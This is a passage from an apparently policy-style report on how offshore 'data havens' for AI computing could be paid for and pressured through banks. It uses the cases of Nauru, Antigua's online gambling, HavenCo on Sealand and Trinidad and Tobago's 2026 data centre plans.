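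There is no evidence that Australia has threatened to take Nauru's bank away. Removing the bank would hurt thousands of ordinary customers and defeat part of the treaty's purpose, which was to keep the Bank of China out. A threat to delay budget support would be more believable, and quietly refusing to bank the data centre's operator would be easier still. A small state that hosted computing against its sponsor's wishes is therefore more likely to face selective pressure like this than to lose payment services entirely.

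### Could a Chinese bank replace the Western ones?

A host state might try to escape this pressure by inviting a Chinese bank. Besides showing interest in Nauru, the Bank of China opened a representative office in Papua New Guinea in 2023 and signalled that it would seek a full banking licence there. Dinny McMahon, who researches Chinese markets at the consultancy Trivium, told Dziedzic that taking over in Nauru would be a political decision for China, which could judge the cost worth bearing. That would solve the problem of low profits, at least while the political interest lasted, but the host state would still depend on a foreign sponsor.

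Nauru could have kept using the Australian dollar with the Bank of China as its bank. McMahon explained that the Bank of China would settle Australian-dollar payments through its accounts with Australian banks. Those banks could therefore still question or refuse payments. Jess Collins of the Lowy Institute warned that other banks would see Nauru as riskier if a Chinese bank replaced a heavily regulated Australian one, and that more correspondent banks might then leave the region. Nobody has tested that prediction in Nauru, and Article 5 now requires Australia's agreement before the Bank of China could operate there.

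Renminbi payments would depend less on Western banks. McMahon expected the Bank of China to encourage customers in Nauru to use the Chinese currency over time, though not to force them. A data haven operator that bought Chinese processors, generators and cooling equipment could pay for them in renminbi without an Australian or American correspondent bank, but it would need income in renminbi or a bank willing to exchange its dollars.

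US dollar payments are the hardest to keep out of US jurisdiction. A Chinese bank on the island could send them through an American correspondent or its own New York branch, but either would have to follow American law. It would also have far more to lose than an island bank if US authorities restricted its dollar accounts, because it needs them for customers worldwide. It might accept a loss on a Nauru branch for political reasons and still refuse to process a data haven's dollar payments.

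## Antigua and Barbuda: offshore gambling servers and blocked payments

In the late 1990s, gambling companies set up servers in Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean state of about 64,000 people, to take bets over the internet. Antigua licensed the companies, but most of their customers lived in the United States, where the Justice Department considered all online gambling illegal. From 2000, American card issuers began to refuse payments to gambling sites. The companies had trouble getting money from their customers, whereas banks in Belize had trouble sending money out of the country. Antigua's case is the closest precedent for a data haven that sells a service to people whose own government objects to it.

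### Licences, firms and jobs

Antigua offered low taxes and light supervision. A 1994 law provided for a tax-free zone open to gambling and other companies. In 1997 an internet casino licence cost $100,000 a year, and the country did not tax income or capital gains, according to the Los Angeles Times article *‘Virtual Casinos’ Cash In on Lax Rules in Antigua*. The Las Vegas Sun reported that Antigua wanted another source of income because hurricanes had hurt tourism. *The Antigua-United States Online Gambling Dispute* (Wohl, 2009) notes that the country also had good fibre-optic connections.

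Online gambling became Antigua's second-largest employer after tourism, but estimates of its size differ widely. Trinidad and Tobago Newsday's *Protecting US casinos from competition* (2003) gives 112 operators and about 5,000 workers for 1999. For 2001, Wohl gives 93 licensed companies and 1,900 workers, while Antigua's gambling regulator later counted only 1,014 people employed directly by licence holders. The 5,000 figure is probably too high even for the peak. When Antigua had to defend its numbers before trade arbitrators, its first estimate for 1999 was 3,000, including jobs in other businesses that depended on gambling.

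The government's estimate of its lost licence fees also looks high. By September 2003 only 31 companies held licences, and the government put its losses since 1999 at $33.3 million. At $100,000 each, the 81 lost licences would have brought in $8.1 million a year, or $32.4 million over four years. The estimate would therefore be about right if all 81 companies had left in 1999, but 93 companies still held licences in 2001.

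The consultancy Global Betting and Gaming Consultants estimated that 80 to 90 per cent of the companies' income came from Americans, and some operators put the share as high as 95 per cent. The usual estimate for the industry worldwide was 50 to 70 per cent.

### Money that bypassed the island

The consultancy estimated that Antigua's gambling companies took in $1.63 billion in 2001 after paying out winnings, more than twice the country's GDP. Wohl cites a far lower estimate, with revenue peaking at $90 million in 1999. The arbitrators thought the consultancy's figures for the early years were generous. But the companies' revenue could plausibly have been much larger than the island's income, because most of the money never reached the island.

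*United States* (2007), the World Trade Organization arbitrators' decision, summarises Antigua's evidence on the companies' finances. Antigua said that the companies did not use its commercial banks for gambling payments. It also said that they bought their most expensive inputs abroad, including computers, software, advertising and financial services, and sent much of their profit abroad. Antigua had a reason to say this, since it needed to explain why such large sums did not appear in official statistics. But a data haven's operator would probably choose the same arrangement.

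In April 1999, FinCEN's *Enhanced Scrutiny for Transactions Involving Antigua and Barbuda* (1999) advised banks to examine every payment to or from Antigua more closely. The US Treasury Department's *Treasury Warns Banks on Transactions with Antigua and Barbuda* (1999) said that Antigua's government had weakened its money-laundering laws and its supervision of offshore banks. FinCEN withdrew the advisory in August 2001, after Antigua had reformed its laws. Some gambling companies left while the advisory was in force, but Antigua told the arbitrators that it could measure damage to its gambling exports only from 2002. The advisory seems to have done the industry little harm, probably because gamblers' money went to banks in other countries.

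### How a bank recognises a bet

The measure that did hurt gambling companies was aimed at a type of purchase, wherever the seller was. Visa and MasterCard had long given each merchant a code for its line of business. In about 1998 they refined the system so that banks could recognise online gambling, as GAO's *Internet Gambling* (2002) explains. A $100 deposit at an Antiguan casino would go through these steps:

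1. The gambler enters a card number on the casino's website.
2. The casino's bank, called the acquirer, asks for payment through the Visa or MasterCard network. The request carries one code for gambling and another for an online sale.
3. The bank that issued the card, called the issuer, reads the two codes. If it has decided to refuse online gambling, its computer rejects the request automatically.
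4. The casino gets no money, and the gambler has to find another way to pay.

Banks could not tell from the codes whether a bet was legal. A card issuer that refused all payments with these codes also stopped Americans on holiday from using their cards to gamble in countries that allowed it. Some banks refused payments for online bets on American horse races, although the racing industry considered those bets lawful. The card networks have since made the codes more specific. PaymentsJournal's *Credit Cards and Gambling* lists separate codes for government lotteries, regulated online casinos, and horse and dog racing.

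Card issuers had commercial reasons to refuse gambling payments before any law required it. Some gamblers who lost money would not pay their card bills, arguing that the debt was illegal. One bank sued such a customer, who countersued because the bank had let her gamble in a state where it was against the law. In the settlement, the gambling sites had to pay her debts to the banks.

Eight large card issuers, which handled more than 80 per cent of American spending on Visa and MasterCard, began blocking gambling payments between early 2000 and June 2002. American Express and Discover refused to accept gambling sites as merchants. By late 2002, some casino operators estimated that banks were rejecting four in five card payment requests.

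Some gambling companies tried to get around the blocks by using a false code or submitting payments through another merchant's account. The card networks responded by fining acquirers, and one network made test deposits at gambling sites to check the codes. An issuer told GAO that it had reversed hundreds of thousands of wrongly coded payments, which put several operators out of business.

Payment services such as PayPal were a bigger gap. A gambler could put money into a PayPal account by card and then send it to a casino, and the card issuer would often see only a payment to PayPal. In the summer of 2002, two thirds of the 162 working gambling sites that GAO surveyed advertised PayPal. More than half offered bank transfers.

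### New York's agreements and the 2006 act

Members of Congress had been trying to ban internet gambling since 1996 without success. New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, instead pressured payment companies. In June 2002 Citibank, the largest American card issuer, agreed to refuse online gambling payments after previously resisting, as Reed Smith Hall Dickler's *Citibank Promises To Block Online Gambling Credit Card Charges* (2002) notes. The agreement covered cardholders across the country, according to Fox News' *Citibank Agrees to Ban Internet Gambling With Its Credit Cards*. Citibank also paid $400,000 to groups that helped families harmed by gambling. CBS News' *Citibank Drops Its Poker Face* lists Bank of America, MBNA and Chase Manhattan among the companies that had already begun blocking such payments.

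Spitzer turned to PayPal that summer. It served 260 gambling merchants, a business that had grown because card issuers were refusing direct payments, the Associated Press reported in Government Technology's *New York Online Gambling Case Settled* (2002). PayPal agreed to stop handling New Yorkers' gambling payments by 1 September and to pay the state $200,000, according to Pinsent Masons' *PayPal settles on-line gambling case*. EBay, which was buying PayPal, had promised to end the gambling business, and PayPal had left it by December. Spitzer, a state attorney general, had thus helped to close two of the main payment routes for the whole country.

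Congress followed with the Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act of 2006. The act makes it a crime for an unlawful internet gambling business to accept card payments, cheques or electronic transfers, and it enlists banks and other payment companies to block such payments, as Yeh and Doyle (2010) explain in *Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act (UIGEA) and Its Implementing Regulations*. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve wrote a rule requiring payment companies, from June 2010, to have written procedures for identifying and blocking forbidden payments. Card issuers could comply by refusing transactions coded as gambling, as most already did. For wire transfers, the duty falls on the bank that receives the money for the gambling company. Offshore companies usually banked abroad, so the rule left a gap for wire transfers to them.

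All these measures stopped customers' money from reaching gambling companies. They did not stop an Antiguan shop from paying for imported food, or a casino from buying servers with money it already had. By contrast, when an island bank loses its only correspondent, none of its customers can send or receive international payments through it.

### What happened to the industry

The arbitrators collected the most consistent figures. Jobs come from Antigua's regulator and revenue from the consultancy.

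| Year | Gambling jobs in Antigua | Antigua's revenue | World revenue | Antigua's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1,014 | $1,630 million | $3,530 million | 46% |
| 2002 | 328 | $1,693 million | $4,380 million | 39% |
| 2003 | 431 | $1,185 million | $5,650 million | 21% |
| 2004 | 492 | $1,145 million | $8,930 million | 13% |
| 2005 | 628 | $1,138 million | $11,890 million | 10% |
| 2006 | 442 | $1,086 million | $15,320 million | 7% |

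Antigua's revenue fell by a third in five years, while online gambling worldwide more than quadrupled. Analysts had expected the card blocks to cut world revenue for 2003 from $5.0 billion to $4.2 billion, but the consultancy later put it at $5.65 billion. Although the two estimates come from different firms, the blocks clearly did not stop the industry from growing, even in North America, where gamblers spent more every year.

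Payment blocks alone can't explain Antigua's decline, because they applied equally to its neighbours. Between 2001 and 2006, gambling revenue in the rest of Central and South America and the Caribbean rose from $767 million to $2,066 million. The arbitrators therefore attributed part of Antigua's loss to competition. Antigua replied that it depended more than others on American sports betting, while much of the growth elsewhere was in poker. It also said the three best-known American prosecutions had involved operators with Antiguan licences, and that many companies had moved to Europe between 2001 and 2003 because they felt safer there.

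The figures for jobs and revenue are hard to reconcile, because two thirds of the jobs disappeared in 2002 while revenue rose by 4 per cent. Companies may have moved staff abroad before moving their servers, or the consultancy may have credited Antigua with revenue that had already moved elsewhere.

The table covers only the first months of the 2006 act. PartyGaming, then the largest online poker company, stopped taking bets from Americans when President Bush signed the act in October. It was listed on the London Stock Exchange, so it had more to lose from breaking American law than a small private company. Other operators stayed in the American market and relied on payment processors willing to handle their money.

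### A win at the World Trade Organization

Antigua complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in March 2003. It argued that the United States had promised to open its market for "recreational services" to foreign companies, and that the promise included gambling. The United States replied that it had never intended to include gambling when it made the commitment in the early 1990s. The WTO's judges held that the wording counted, whatever the United States had intended.

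In its final ruling, in April 2005, the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that the United States could ban online betting to protect public morals. But American law seemed to let domestic companies take online bets on horse races, and the United States had not shown that it treated foreign companies the same way. It had until April 2006 to fix this but left its laws unchanged, and six months after the deadline Congress passed the payments act.

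In 2007 Antigua asked for permission to retaliate by $3.4 billion a year, while the United States put the loss at $500,000. The arbitrators settled on $21 million. Wohl shows that they reached this figure by averaging two calculations, one based on the consultancy's revenue figures and the other on typical revenue per employee.

| Antigua's average yearly loss | Revenue figures | Revenue per employee |
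|---|---|---|
| Before adjustments | $304 million | $196 million |
| After allowing for competitors | $164 million | $128 million |
| Horse racing only, about 11% | $18 million | $14 million |
| After allowing for market growth | $23 million | $18 million |

The restriction to horse racing reduced the award the most. Without it, the award would have been about nine times as large. *The Gambling Arbitration* (2007) records that the US Trade Representative's office was pleased that the award was less than one-hundredth of Antigua's claim.

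Trade retaliation usually means a tariff on the other country's goods, but Antigua would have hurt itself more than the United States by making imports more expensive. The arbitrators instead allowed it to suspend American copyrights, patents and trademarks up to the value of the award. It could, for example, let local companies sell American films without paying the owners. The WTO formally authorised this in January 2013, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *Antigua To Retaliate Against US By Suspending IP Rights Protection* (2013). Antigua had still not used the right by June 2014, according to the same publication's *Bark But No Bite* (2014).

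The two governments have never settled. An opinion article in the Jamaica Observer (2016) said that the United States had paid nothing and had collected $1.2 billion in fines and seizures from people and operators in Antigua by 2015. That is 57 times the yearly award. In January 2025, Antigua said that a settlement might take "another generation" (Jamaica Observer, *Antigua believes another generation will be needed to settle WTO dispute*, 2025). USTR's page on the case, *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services*, lists it as pending.

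The WTO ruling gave Antigua something to bargain with but did not restore any payments, because it bound the American government and did not require Citibank or Visa to serve casinos. In May 2007 the United States began withdrawing its WTO commitment on gambling, the first time a member had responded to a ruling in this way. It had to compensate other members, and it settled with the European Union, Japan, Canada and Australia by opening markets such as warehousing and postal services. A host state that relied on a trade agreement to protect its sales of computing could lose that protection in the same way.

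### Computing for a few customers, or for none

Merchant codes would do little to block payments to a data haven that sold computing to large companies. A gambling site with 10,000 customers who each deposit $100 a month by card receives 120,000 payments a year, worth $12 million, which banks can sort only by code. A computing company with ten customers who each pay $1 million a month receives 120 bank transfers a year, worth $120 million. These transfers carry no merchant code, and a rule against all payments for computing would also block payments to ordinary cloud companies.

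A government could instead forbid payments to a named operator. This would probably work better against computing than it did against gambling, because ten large customers are easy to find. American prosecutors used laws that applied to gambling businesses, not individual gamblers. A corporate customer has offices, employees and auditors, and would be unlikely to risk prosecution for cheaper or less restricted computing. The operator might sell through a company in a third country, as casinos took money through PayPal, but hiding $1 million a month from a customer's auditors and bank would be harder than hiding a $100 bet.

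Banks would have less reason, however, to block payments for offshore computing on their own. They refused gambling payments early partly because gamblers disowned their debts, and Spitzer could point to existing laws against gambling. A company that pays for computing by bank transfer creates no such debt, and its bank would probably wait for a law or a clear warning from a regulator. A block would also do less harm if the customers lived in countries that did not object. Antigua's companies were unusually exposed because one hostile country supplied at least four fifths of their revenue.

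If a data haven's operator used the computers itself, for example to train its own AI models, there would be no customer payments to stop. It could pay for the site through an account abroad, with investors' money or profits from another business. The measures used against Antigua's casinos would not affect it until it sold something. Even then, the code on a card payment would show what it was selling, not where it had trained the model. To interfere earlier, a government would have to stop the operator's own payments for processors, fuel and wages, which the gambling blocks did not target.

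The prosecutions are more relevant to an offshore data haven than the payment blocks. In 1998 American prosecutors charged 21 US citizens connected with offshore gambling sites. One was Jay Cohen, who ran the World Sports Exchange from Antigua, where the business was legal. He returned to the United States to fight the charges, was convicted in 2000 and was sentenced to 21 months in prison. Some of the others stayed abroad as fugitives.

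## HavenCo on Sealand: how a data haven paid its bills

Sealand is a Second World War anti-aircraft fort in the North Sea, about seven miles off the English coast. The family that occupies it claims it is an independent country. In 2000 HavenCo, a start-up founded by American programmers, began hosting servers there for customers who wanted to avoid other countries' laws. Sealand issued its own coins and stamps but apparently never had a bank, so HavenCo had to pay for everything through banks in other countries.

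### The fort and its tenants

Roy Bates, a former British army major and pirate radio broadcaster, occupied the fort in the 1960s, when it stood outside British waters, and declared it independent in 1967. The following year a British court acquitted him of firearms offences because the law did not reach that far out to sea. According to Grimmelmann (2012), Britain extended its waters from three miles to twelve in 1987 and has claimed jurisdiction over the fort ever since, but has never forced a confrontation. *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law*, where Grimmelmann gives this account, is a legal history based partly on HavenCo's own documents.

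HavenCo's founders, Ryan Lackey and Sean and Jo Hastings, met in Anguilla, a British territory in the Caribbean where foreigners often register companies. They had hoped to run internet businesses there, but Anguilla banned gambling and pornography, and its courts could shut a company down. Sealand promised to allow almost anything except spam, hacking and child pornography.

### Where the money came from

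The founders drafted papers for a Sealand corporation but registered HavenCo in Anguilla, then moved it to Cyprus. (A biography of Hastings published by the Lifeboat Foundation gives the Channel Islands instead of Cyprus.) A Sealand registration would have been little use to a bank or an investor, because neither Britain nor the United States recognised Sealand as a state. Companies House, the British company registry, also lists a HavenCo Limited, registered in August 2000 and dissolved in 2005.

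*Welcome to Sealand. Now Bugger Off*, a *Wired* cover story (Garfinkel, 2000), lists HavenCo's first investors. Avi Freedman, an executive at the internet company Akamai, committed $500,000, Joichi Ito of Infoseek Japan $200,000, and anonymous backers $400,000. The founders expected another $2.5 million. Computerworld (2000) reported a target of $3 million, and the Los Angeles Business Journal put the amount raised at between $1 million and $2 million. According to *HavenCo* (Lackey, 2003), the slides for a conference talk Lackey gave after leaving the company, HavenCo never raised the full sum.

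Later, money came in small amounts by Western Union and credit card. In a second talk, in 2015, Lackey recalled that whenever he flew to Boston, Freedman would hand him about $10,000 in cash, which he used to pay bills.

### Where it went

| Cost | Who received the money, or how HavenCo paid |
|---|---|
| Lease of the fort | The Bates family, who lived mainly in Essex: $250,000 in cash and shares at first, with larger sums due later |
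| Servers and routers | Ordinary manufacturers, such as Juniper Networks of California |
| Network links | The British arm of Winstar, an American telecoms company, plus a satellite provider and data centres in London and Amsterdam |
| Transport | Boats from the English coast, or a helicopter at about $5,000 a trip |
| Security guards | Cash from staff members' personal accounts |

In *Answers From Sealand*, published on Slashdot in July 2000, Lackey explained that HavenCo ordered its hardware from established suppliers and inspected it before installation. The company made its own electricity with diesel generators, which at one stage burned two 55-gallon drums of fuel a day, or about 40,000 gallons a year.

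None of these payments needed a bank on Sealand. Even the rent went to people who lived mostly in England, where Michael Bates, Roy's son, ran a shellfish business.

Neither Lackey nor Grimmelmann names HavenCo's bank, though the company may have had an account in one of the places where it was registered. Its founders and investors seem to have handled much of its money personally. Lackey said the company had "no real accounting", and he ran his personal credit cards up to their limits to pay the guards. By 2003 he was still about $40,000 in debt because of HavenCo, and said it owed him $220,000 in expenses.

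### Sixty-five million dollars and ten customers

| | What the founders planned | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Up to $65 million by the end of the third year | No published figure, but about enough to cover cash costs in summer 2001 |
| Customers | Large companies and online businesses | About ten, mostly gambling sites |
| Staff | 19 by the end of the first year | Usually one or two people on the fort |
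| Network speed | Nearly 1,000 megabits per second by the end of 2000 | 0.128 megabits until the winter, then 8 |
| Equipment | Millions of dollars' worth, filling the fort's legs | Five mostly empty racks |

HavenCo's cheapest hosting plan cost $750 a month, or $9,000 a year. HavenCo would have had to sell more than 7,200 of these plans to take in the forecast $65 million. Ten customers on that plan would have paid $90,000 a year in total. Some probably paid more, but revenue was clearly a tiny fraction of the forecast.

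Lackey was more cheerful in public at the time. In *Re*, an email to a cryptography mailing list, Lackey (2001) wrote that HavenCo "at least is profitable". Two years later he explained that it had roughly broken even that summer by not paying salaries. The later account is more credible because he no longer had to attract customers and it made his own earlier claims look bad.

### Customers who could not get paid

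HavenCo could pay its suppliers, but its customers had trouble collecting money from theirs. In 2015 Lackey called this the biggest problem with the product. Suppose a casino wanted to run its website from Sealand and take bets by card:

1. To accept cards, the casino needed a bank account and a company that the bank would recognise. It could get neither on Sealand.
2. It therefore registered a company and opened an account in another country.
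3. It now had a business in a place that allowed gambling, and could rent a server there. By Lackey's estimate, HavenCo charged about ten times as much as a comparable data centre on land.
4. The casino rented the local server and rarely came back to HavenCo.

A local bank might not have solved this, since Antigua had banks and said that its gambling companies did not use them for customers' bets. As a recognised state, Antigua could give its casinos a gambling licence and a company registration, which probably helped them to open accounts abroad. Sealand's documents did not have the same standing. A data haven in a recognised country would have this advantage over HavenCo, at least until foreign banks came to distrust that country's licences.

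Lackey wanted to bypass banks with anonymous electronic cash. In 2002 he planned an online currency backed by 10 kilograms of gold, but Sealand blocked it because it might look like money laundering. Customers could have paid a casino without cards, but the casino would still have needed a bank or an exchange to convert the currency into dollars, as holders of the Marshall Islands' digital bond do.

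### No record of a bank refusing HavenCo

Neither Lackey nor Grimmelmann records a bank or card processor refusing to serve HavenCo. Lackey complained that Sealand offered customers no way to take payments, which is different from a bank closing an account. He also said that legal and regulatory pressure was never an issue, and that the few legal threats HavenCo received were cursory and mostly civil.

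In their 2006 book *Who Controls the Internet?*, the legal scholars Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu present HavenCo as a company humbled by governments' power over intermediaries, especially banks. Grimmelmann summarises their argument and calls it incomplete rather than wrong. The argument fits HavenCo's customers better than HavenCo itself, because the customers did have to go where banks would serve them. The card blocks that hit Antigua's casinos may also have hurt HavenCo's main group of customers, but there is no direct evidence of this.

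The absence of a refusal is weak evidence that banks would tolerate a data haven. HavenCo was tiny and did little to provoke anyone, and a bank that held its account might have seen only a small hosting company registered in Cyprus.

### Why the business failed

HavenCo overestimated how many people needed its service. Companies with offices and staff in a country gained little from moving only their data abroad. *Wired* had imagined a German construction company that kept its email on Sealand so that a court could not seize it, but a German court could order the company to hand over the email, wherever the server was, and punish its managers if they refused. Professional criminals had little need for HavenCo either, because they could rent servers elsewhere with stolen credit cards. HavenCo's one publicly named client, the Tibetan government in exile, later moved its website to a hosting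 company in Arkansas.

Cost was a separate problem. When the founders made their plans, internet capacity sold for $1,000 to $2,000 per megabit per second. After the dot-com crash, the price fell to around $10, by Lackey's recollection. HavenCo was still paying about $500, partly because it bought so little. It also had to run a boat and generators, which a data centre in London did not need.

The founders made things worse by leaving sales enquiries unanswered while they argued about which software to use for replies. Sean and Jo Hastings left in the summer of 2000, within months of the launch. When Winstar went bankrupt, Sealand lost its land connection for more than two months. A satellite link replaced it within a week but was so slow that many customers left.

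HavenCo later quarrelled with the Bates family. It had fallen behind on the large payments it owed Sealand, but Michael Bates was also its chief executive and did not press for them. In autumn 2001 an adviser to the family began to argue that HavenCo was damaging Sealand's campaign for recognition. The following year the family turned down a film-streaming business because it feared that the United States would pressure Britain, which would then pressure Sealand. In November 2002 the family took over HavenCo under an agreement. Lackey said that the family broke the agreement within days, kept his personal servers and repaid none of his expenses. Michael Bates disputes this, and says that he too put a great deal into the company and got almost nothing back.

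Weak demand and high costs probably hurt HavenCo more than the quarrel did, since it had only about ten customers before the adviser arrived. But the quarrel ended any chance it had of recovering. Lackey thought the film business and several others that approached HavenCo in 2002 could have been very profitable, though he had made optimistic forecasts before.

The dispute also exposed a weakness in HavenCo's legal plan. Grimmelmann argues that the company failed because it had too little law to rely on, having rejected the authority of the outside courts that might have protected it from Sealand. Lackey considered suing, but he thought the case would cost more than he could recover and would probably end with a ruling against Sealand's independence. A company in a recognised state could at least sue in local courts, although a small government might still change the rules or seize its equipment.

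HavenCo continued under the family's control, and in 2007 it returned with a redesigned website and stricter terms that banned copyright infringement and pornography that was illegal in the European Union. The website went offline in 2008. By then the servers may no longer have been on Sealand. Lackey believes the family had quietly moved them ashore to save money. His evidence is that the servers answered signals too quickly to be out at sea and kept running through a serious fire on the fort in 2006.

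### Foreign law came with foreign suppliers

Paying through other countries let HavenCo operate from a place without banks, but it also gave those countries ways to stop it. British authorities could have acted against the Felixstowe building that relayed its data, the equipment in London or the boats that carried its supplies, and a court in Cyprus could have acted against the company itself. HavenCo's founders knew this, and the fallback in their business plan was to accept British law and operate as an ordinary British data centre.

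The risk limited what HavenCo would host, even though no government acted and the company claimed to answer to nobody. Jo Hastings told Garfinkel that Freedman, an investor, had insisted on avoiding anything that might lead police or internet providers to cut the connections on the mainland. HavenCo banned spam, for example, although it was generally legal in 2000.

Customers were also within reach of the courts, even with their servers on Sealand. One sold unauthorised software that speeded up IBM minicomputers. IBM sued, and the case settled in 2005.

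HavenCo shows that an operator can run servers in a territory with no banking system, but only on a very small scale. It had five mostly empty racks, whereas a large AI site today has thousands of full ones, too many to buy with Western Union transfers and a founder's credit cards. Its operator would need a bank willing to make large payments to chip manufacturers, and the bank would want to know what the computers were for.

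## Trinidad and Tobago's 2026 plans and the payments an island AI site needs

On 10 July 2026 the government of Trinidad and Tobago, a Caribbean state of about 1.5 million people, signed memorandums of understanding with two American companies that want to develop AI data centres there. The smaller site would start at 150 megawatts (MW), about a ninth of the country's peak demand, whereas HavenCo needed power for a few racks of servers.

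Neither project is an attempt to escape regulation. The prime minister's office said the US government had helped bring the parties together, according to Gibbs (2026), *Trinidad and Tobago signs deals with U.S. companies for data centers*, an Associated Press report. An American embassy official has publicly promoted the plans, and nobody seems to have offered the companies an exemption from other countries' rules. The plans still give a realistic idea of how large a site a data haven might want and what that site would have to buy.

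### The 300, 150 and 800 megawatt figures

One memorandum is with Ernst & Young LLP (EY), the American arm of the accounting and consulting firm, which intends to find partners to develop a 300 MW data centre. The other is with Hummingbird AI Holdings, which proposes a 150 MW site that might later grow to 500 MW. Hummingbird hopes to start operating in the first quarter of 2028. These figures come from the government's statement, carried in TTT's *Government Signs Three MOUs For Potential US$5 Billion Investment*, and add up as follows.

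| | First stage | Possible later size |
|---|---|---|
| EY and partners | 300 MW | 300 MW |
| Hummingbird | 150 MW | 500 MW |
| Total | 450 MW | 800 MW |

W.Media's trade news report *EY and Hummingbird AI to develop up to 800 MW* (2026) uses the larger total in its headline. Some local reports say Hummingbird will expand by another 500 MW, which would bring the total to 950 MW, but the government's statement describes expansion "to" 500 MW. The government also expects more than US$5 billion of investment and 5,000 jobs, but those figures include a third memorandum, about reopening a steel plant.

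Gibbs calls the agreements the first of their kind with a Caribbean country. News Room's *Guyana inks new MoU for state-of-the-art AI data centre* (2025) reported that Guyana signed a memorandum with the American chipmaker Cerebras in November 2025 for a site of up to 100 MW. Whether Gibbs is right depends on whether Guyana counts as a Caribbean country, since it is on the South American mainland but belongs to the Caribbean Community.

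A site this far from its customers makes most sense for training AI models. Heather West, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, says in GZERO Media's *Small countries are betting big on AI data centers* that training needs a lot of electricity but can happen almost anywhere. She also says that a site used to answer users' questions has to be close to them. Trinidad has natural gas and several undersea cables.

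### What is binding, and who would finance it

Very little in the plans is binding. The government says the memorandums set up a framework for studies and do not approve construction. Ian Narine points out in his Trinidad and Tobago Guardian column *About those AI data centres* (2026) that a memorandum does not show that anyone has raised money, transferred land, contracted for electricity and water or hired a builder. Hummingbird agrees that it can't build until it has engineering studies, environmental assessments and official approvals.

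Hummingbird has no track record as a company. Its founder, the Trinidadian entrepreneur Marc-Kwesi Farrell, told Javeed (2026), in *Major data centre already in works in T&T but location a secret*, that he and his partners set it up in Delaware specifically for this project. (The secret data centre in the headline is a separate state project, paid for with a US$120 million development bank loan.) Hummingbird's four leaders say they have together overseen more than $10 billion of infrastructure. *Hummingbird AI defends proposed T&T data centre project* (Trinidad and Tobago Guardian, 2026) reports that the company is in confidential talks with American institutional investors and infrastructure funds. Hummingbird also has a letter from the Shaw Group, an American engineering firm that intends to support construction and power generation, but the letter provides no money.

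The EY project is at an earlier stage. Narine notes that nobody has publicly named its developer, financier, operator or main customer.

Lenders might want to see that customers have already signed up. The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank's private-sector arm, plans to help finance two neighbouring data centres in Johor, Malaysia, one of more than 150 MW and one of more than 270 MW. The IFC's *AirTrunk Johor* (2026) describes the smaller one as "fully contracted", so customers have committed to pay for all of it. Hummingbird does not seem to have announced any customers. If it finds investors, they will probably be American.

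### What the electricity would cost

Neither company has a published price for power. The best guide is the price ordinary businesses pay, which was 5.3 US cents per kilowatt-hour in June 2025, or $53 per megawatt-hour (MWh), according to GlobalPetrolPrices' *Trinidad and Tobago electricity prices*. A 150 MW site that runs at 80 per cent of its capacity uses 150 × 8,760 hours × 0.8, or about 1.05 million MWh a year. At the June 2025 price, that power would cost about $56 million a year.

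Electricity is cheap because the state-owned National Gas Company sells gas to the electricity utility at a low price. Dax Driver, a former head of the country's Energy Chamber, estimates that the company charges the utility US$1.90 per million British thermal units (mmbtu), a standard measure of gas. Light manufacturers pay $5.30 and petrochemical plants more than $6. Driver's figures appear in the Trinidad and Tobago Guardian's *Driver questions power supply for proposed data centres*.

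This discount would be worth roughly $39 million a year to a 150 MW data centre. Driver calculates that the two sites would use more than 10,000 MWh a day, which is 40 to 45 per cent of current consumption, so the country uses about 25,000 MWh a day. Its power stations burn 280 to 300 million cubic feet of gas a day to produce this, according to TechNewsTT's *The data centre dilemma* (2026). That is roughly 11 mmbtu per MWh, so each MWh would cost about $37 more if the utility had to pay the manufacturers' price for gas. A new, more efficient power station would need less gas, which would reduce the value of the discount.

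Someone has to bear that cost, and gas is already scarce. Driver notes that Nutrien has shut a large ammonia complex and Methanex a methanol plant because they could not agree on affordable gas supplies. An investor with a 15-year plan would have to consider whether a later government might raise the price or send the gas elsewhere.

Sources also disagree about whether the country has enough generating capacity. Jeff Cernyar, the US embassy's economic officer, said that about a quarter of it goes unused. Driver thinks that the two sites would certainly need new power stations. TechNewsTT puts capacity at more than 2,100 MW and peak demand at about 1,350 MW, which leaves some 750 MW spare. The 450 MW planned for the first stage would fit within that reserve but would cut it to 300 MW, less than half the output of the largest power station. At 800 MW, the sites would need more than the entire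 reserve. The country pays for all of its capacity, used or not, so a data centre that used some of the spare capacity would cost the utility little apart from the gas.

### What has happened since July

Opposition began within days, mainly over water, which most homes receive only on a schedule. A petition calling for independent studies had 11,459 signatures by 13 July, according to EU SEE's *Proposed AI data centres raise transparency, consultation and digital-governance concerns* (2026). The government promised artificial ponds and, if necessary, desalination plants.

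In August, Energy Minister Roodal Moonilal confirmed that the government had agreed to a data centre at Golconda in south Trinidad, inside the Debe Special Economic Zone. Sookraj, who reported this for the Trinidad and Tobago Guardian, does not name the company that would build it. Residents were still asking the minister to mark the site on a map.

The biggest threat to the projects was a possible US tax. In November 2026, President Trump said he would put a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad, but he gave no rate, starting date or legal basis. In the Trinidad and Tobago Guardian's *Trump's threat puts T&T data centre plans in doubt* (2026), the international relations scholar Andy Knight dismissed the remarks as musings, but also said Trinidad needed to know whether the companies would come before it gave away power and water. Such a tax would fall on the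 American companies, so it could stop both projects without affecting any bank account in Port of Spain, the capital.

### A shortage of US dollars

Trinidad and Tobago has a shortage of foreign currency, which is a different problem from losing a correspondent bank. A bank in Port of Spain may have a working account in New York but too few dollars in it to pay for everything its customers want to import. "Not impossible for T&T to become Singapore", an opinion column in the *Trinidad and Tobago Guardian*, expresses hope that data centres will bring in "massive inflows" of foreign currency.

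The inflow of US dollars would probably be modest. A foreign operator would sell US dollars to a local bank to get the local currency it needs. To pay an annual electricity bill of $56 million, it would sell about $4.6 million a month and receive about 31 million Trinidad and Tobago dollars. Wages, taxes and local services would add to this. But the billions spent on chips would move between foreign accounts, so they would not ease the shortage.

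Construction could even make the shortage worse, because a local builder paid in local currency would have to compete with other importers for US dollars to buy imported steel and cable. The operator could prevent this by paying the builder partly in US dollars or ordering the materials itself.

### The cost of a 150 megawatt site

This illustrative example uses no prices from Hummingbird. It assumes that buildings, electrical equipment and cooling cost $12 million per megawatt, and servers, chips and the internal network another $30 million.

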